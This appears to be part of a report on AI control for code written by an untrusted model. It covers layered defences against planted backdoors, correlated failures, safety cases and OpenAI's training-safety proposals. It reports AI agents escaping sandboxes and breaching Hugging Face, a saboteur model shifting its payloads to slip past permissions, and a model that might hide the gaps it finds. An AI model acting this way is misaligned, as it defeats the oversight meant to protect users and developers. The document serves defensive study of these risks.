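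Replaying a past attack takes less work but has the same limitation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident against its expanded monitoring. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but one success in one trial can't rule out a failure rate as high as 95%, and OpenAI already knew what had happened. A real breach in September is better evidence. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

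A low survival rate may still be too high if the saboteur keeps trying. If it writes 100 backdoors, the survival rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 to keep the chance that any gets through down to 1%. To demonstrate that rate, the team would have to plant about 30,000 backdoors and have none survive. I doubt any team could write that many usefully different backdoors. For code where one backdoor would be a disaster, the team also has to limit what a surviving backdoor can reach.

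### Multiplying the layers

Suppose 20% of backdoors survive rewriting and 10% survive the permissions. The share that survives both is

P(survives both) = P(survives rewriting) × P(survives permissions, given that it survived rewriting)

If 20% of backdoors survive rewriting, 10% get past the permissions, and the two failures are independent, then 20% × 10% = 2% get past both. If every backdoor that gets past the permissions also survives rewriting, the share is 10%. It can't be higher, because only 10% get past the permissions.

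Rewriting and permissions can easily miss the same backdoors because of the kind of payload they carry. Suppose 900 of 1,000 backdoors have side-effect payloads and the other 100 have in-function payloads. The permissions block all 900 side effects but none of the corrupted results, which gives the 10% that survive. Rewriting leaves 200 backdoors in place. If 20 of those have in-function payloads, 2% of the original 1,000 survive both layers. If all 100 backdoors with in-function payloads are among the 200, 10% survive both.

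A saboteur that knows about the permissions would stop writing side-effect payloads. The share of payloads that get past the permissions would then rise from 10% to 100%, even though the permissions hadn't changed, and protection would depend entirely on how well rewriting removes in-function payloads. The team should therefore calculate a separate total for each kind of payload and plan around the worst one, because the saboteur controls the mix that determines the average.

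Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods for training safe AI, but the same arithmetic applies to code. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique is often more useful if it fails in different circumstances from the others. In the example above, a layer that lets through 40% of backdoors independently of rewriting would leave 8%, compared with 10% for a stricter layer that fails on the same backdoors as rewriting.

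A team can measure how much the layers' failures overlap by sending every planted backdoor through each layer separately. With 300 backdoors and the rates above, about 60 would survive rewriting and 30 would survive the permissions. About 6 would survive both if the layers failed independently, and up to 30 if they didn't. The team can also send the backdoors through the whole chain and count the survivors. If none of the 300 survives, the 1% bound applies to the whole chain without assuming independence. But this result doesn't show which layer stopped the backdoors, so the team won't know how much protection remains if one layer later breaks.

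Similar overlap distorts estimates of how many flaws two reviewers have missed. If one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 15 are the same, they have found 35 different flaws. The usual estimate of the total is 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40, which leaves 5 that neither found. This assumes that the reviewers find flaws independently. If both tend to notice the same easy ones, more are left than estimated. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a method that accounts for correlation between reviewers.

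### What makes layers fail together

The most avoidable shared cause is a single model that writes both the tests and the rewrite. If it misreads the requirement and thinks that suspended users may log in, it will write a login check that lets them in and tests that pass anyway. If the team has misjudged the model and it is malicious, it can plant a backdoor in the rewrite and write tests that don't trigger it. Having a person or a different model write the tests helps, though an omission in the requirement would still affect the tests, the rewrite and any proof.

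Case A shows how several layers can fail together when they share a test environment. Independent tests, a comparison of versions before release, and a sandbox around the tests all miss the attack because the payload stays inactive outside release builds. A fourth check in the same environment would help very little. Layers may also fail together if nested sandboxes share a kernel, or if one tired person approves the permissions, the merge and the release.

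Outside suppliers can also be a shared cause of failures. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached real systems during outside evaluations. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the evaluation company Irregular said its customers' disclosures all traced back to one issue in one of its test scenarios. Anyone who counted those disclosures as separate failures would have overestimated the number of flaws to fix, and anyone who treated the companies' evaluations as independent checks would have trusted them too much.

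### The defences against Cases A and B

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a judgement or cost supported only by argument. The others are supported by a measurement or the record of a real attack, though sometimes that evidence comes from similar code rather than the exact case.

| Defence | Case A, the event-stream attack | Case B, the secret login value | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
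| Independent tests | Miss it, because the payload is inactive in test builds | Miss a well-hidden value† | The tests include the trigger | Good code sometimes fails over details nobody asked for |
| Removal of unused code | Probably disables it, if the tool reruns the tests after each deletion† | Can remove it, but may also weaken the real check† | No tested result depends on the backdoor, and a trusted fallback exists | Two common tools broke 43% to 45% of unseen tests; BlueChip, with a fallback, slowed programs by under 2% |
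| Proof | Stops it only if the specification also bans outside calls† | Stops it if the specification is complete† | The specification, checker and surrounding code are sound | The best model finished 27 of 43 projects |
| Trusted editing | Unreliable: a model left the payloads in two disguised packages | May delete a plain value but keep a hashed one† | The editor removes code it can't justify | 19% to 35% of rewrites changed behaviour |
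| Regeneration | Removed it from a reconstruction | Removes it if the secret value isn't in the recorded examples† | The model is trustworthy and the record contains no corrupted results | No accepted replacement for 41% of harmless components |
| Voting at run time | Misses it, because the results stay correct† | Stops it unless most versions accept the same value† | The authors don't share a backdoor | About three times the computation† |
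| Sandbox | Misses it in tests; blocks only part of the theft around the finished wallet† | Doesn't stop it† | The trusted computing base works and no unneeded connection is open | Simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor in 2019 |
| Permissions for each component | Stopped it when the build tool ran under NodeShield | Don't stop it† | The list is narrow and applies during the release build | 43% to 251% more memory on servers |
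| Permissions and approvals for the agent | Do little if the payload arrives in an approved package† | Limit how many accounts it exposes, through staged release† | The agent can't change the rules, and approvers pay attention | Agents solved up to 18.3 percentage points fewer tasks |

Experiments directly support two defences for Case A. For Case B, only arguments support the defences that could stop a well-hidden value, though the arguments for proof and voting are strong. A team could fill this gap with fairly little work by having several authors write 60 login checks with different hidden values and running them through each defence.

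The table leaves out delay, the largest burden that AI developers have reported recently. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stronger isolation and reduced privileges required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. The company's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation being monitored. The UK government's AI Security Institute also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident it reported in August, and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most teams have far less to rebuild, but they will probably lose more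 time moving existing work into a new boundary than to the boundary's daily overhead.

### Making a safety case

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to advanced AI and discusses four categories of argument, including that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe and that the control measures around it are strong enough. A safety case for running code from an untrusted model has to rely mostly on the argument about control measures, because the team can't show that the model is harmless or incapable of writing a backdoor.

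For the login check, such a case would have to support at least these claims:

- The team has stated which harms it is guarding against, such as a stranger getting into an account, and how much risk it accepts.
- For each kind of payload, at least one layer stops it, and authors who knew the defences failed to get planted backdoors past the whole chain.
- The team has listed the causes that could make several layers fail together, and has tested the layers in combination.
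- The parts that the team trusts, including the trusted model, the proof checker and the sandbox, deserve that trust.
- The defences in use are the same ones that the team tested, and nobody can skip them to meet a deadline.
- If a backdoor gets through anyway, staged release, narrow permissions and a quick return to the old version keep the damage within the accepted limit.

The case also needs to expire whenever the team changes the untrusted model or widens a permission. A new model may write better backdoors than the ones in the test, so the team has to repeat the test after either change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have begun to estimate the risk that remains after their safeguards, considering how well the safeguards work individually and together.

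#### Containment in OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

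Containment is one of three technical parts of OpenAI's proposal, along with training the model to behave as intended and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the main instructions. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them and the outer network boundary, using versions of the model from the training run. They should do the same to every service the model could reach, such as an internet cache, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The proposal covers only training, so it doesn't establish how safely a developer or its customers can use the finished model's code.

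These attacks are like planted backdoors written by the most capable author available, so they test the boundary harder than a fixed list of old exploits would. They also have the same weakness, because a model that finds a gap might not report it.

The proposal would also have several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

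By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. The company now cuts the whole training cluster off from the internet and runs the model in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines. The report says that, after the Hugging Face incident, nobody should rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Once a model is deployed with wider access, its own behaviour and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. A safety case written for the training sandbox therefore can't be applied unchanged to a product.

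#### Criticism and replies

Safety engineers have questioned how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on long experience in safety-critical industries and want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. The calculations above show one difference from those industries. A valve's failure rate stays useful because the valve can't adapt to the test, but a saboteur may change its behaviour once it learns how the team measured the defences.

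In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says OpenAI's list is good and would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented. But he doesn't think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about the habit of enumerating risks. I share that worry, because a list includes only the risks somebody has thought of, just as planted backdoors test only the hiding places somebody has tried. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. By that standard, a software team would investigate a payload blocked by the sandbox as seriously as one that worked.

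OpenAI had conceded part of this criticism in the proposal by calling safety cases an aspiration. On 30 November it went further, warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That requirement would make the safety case a condition for going ahead, but it doesn't include a way to establish that the case is complete.

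Outside checks are a more practical answer to the objection that developers would be judging their own arguments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that the model hasn't tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the same blogger, thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers will at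 least know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.
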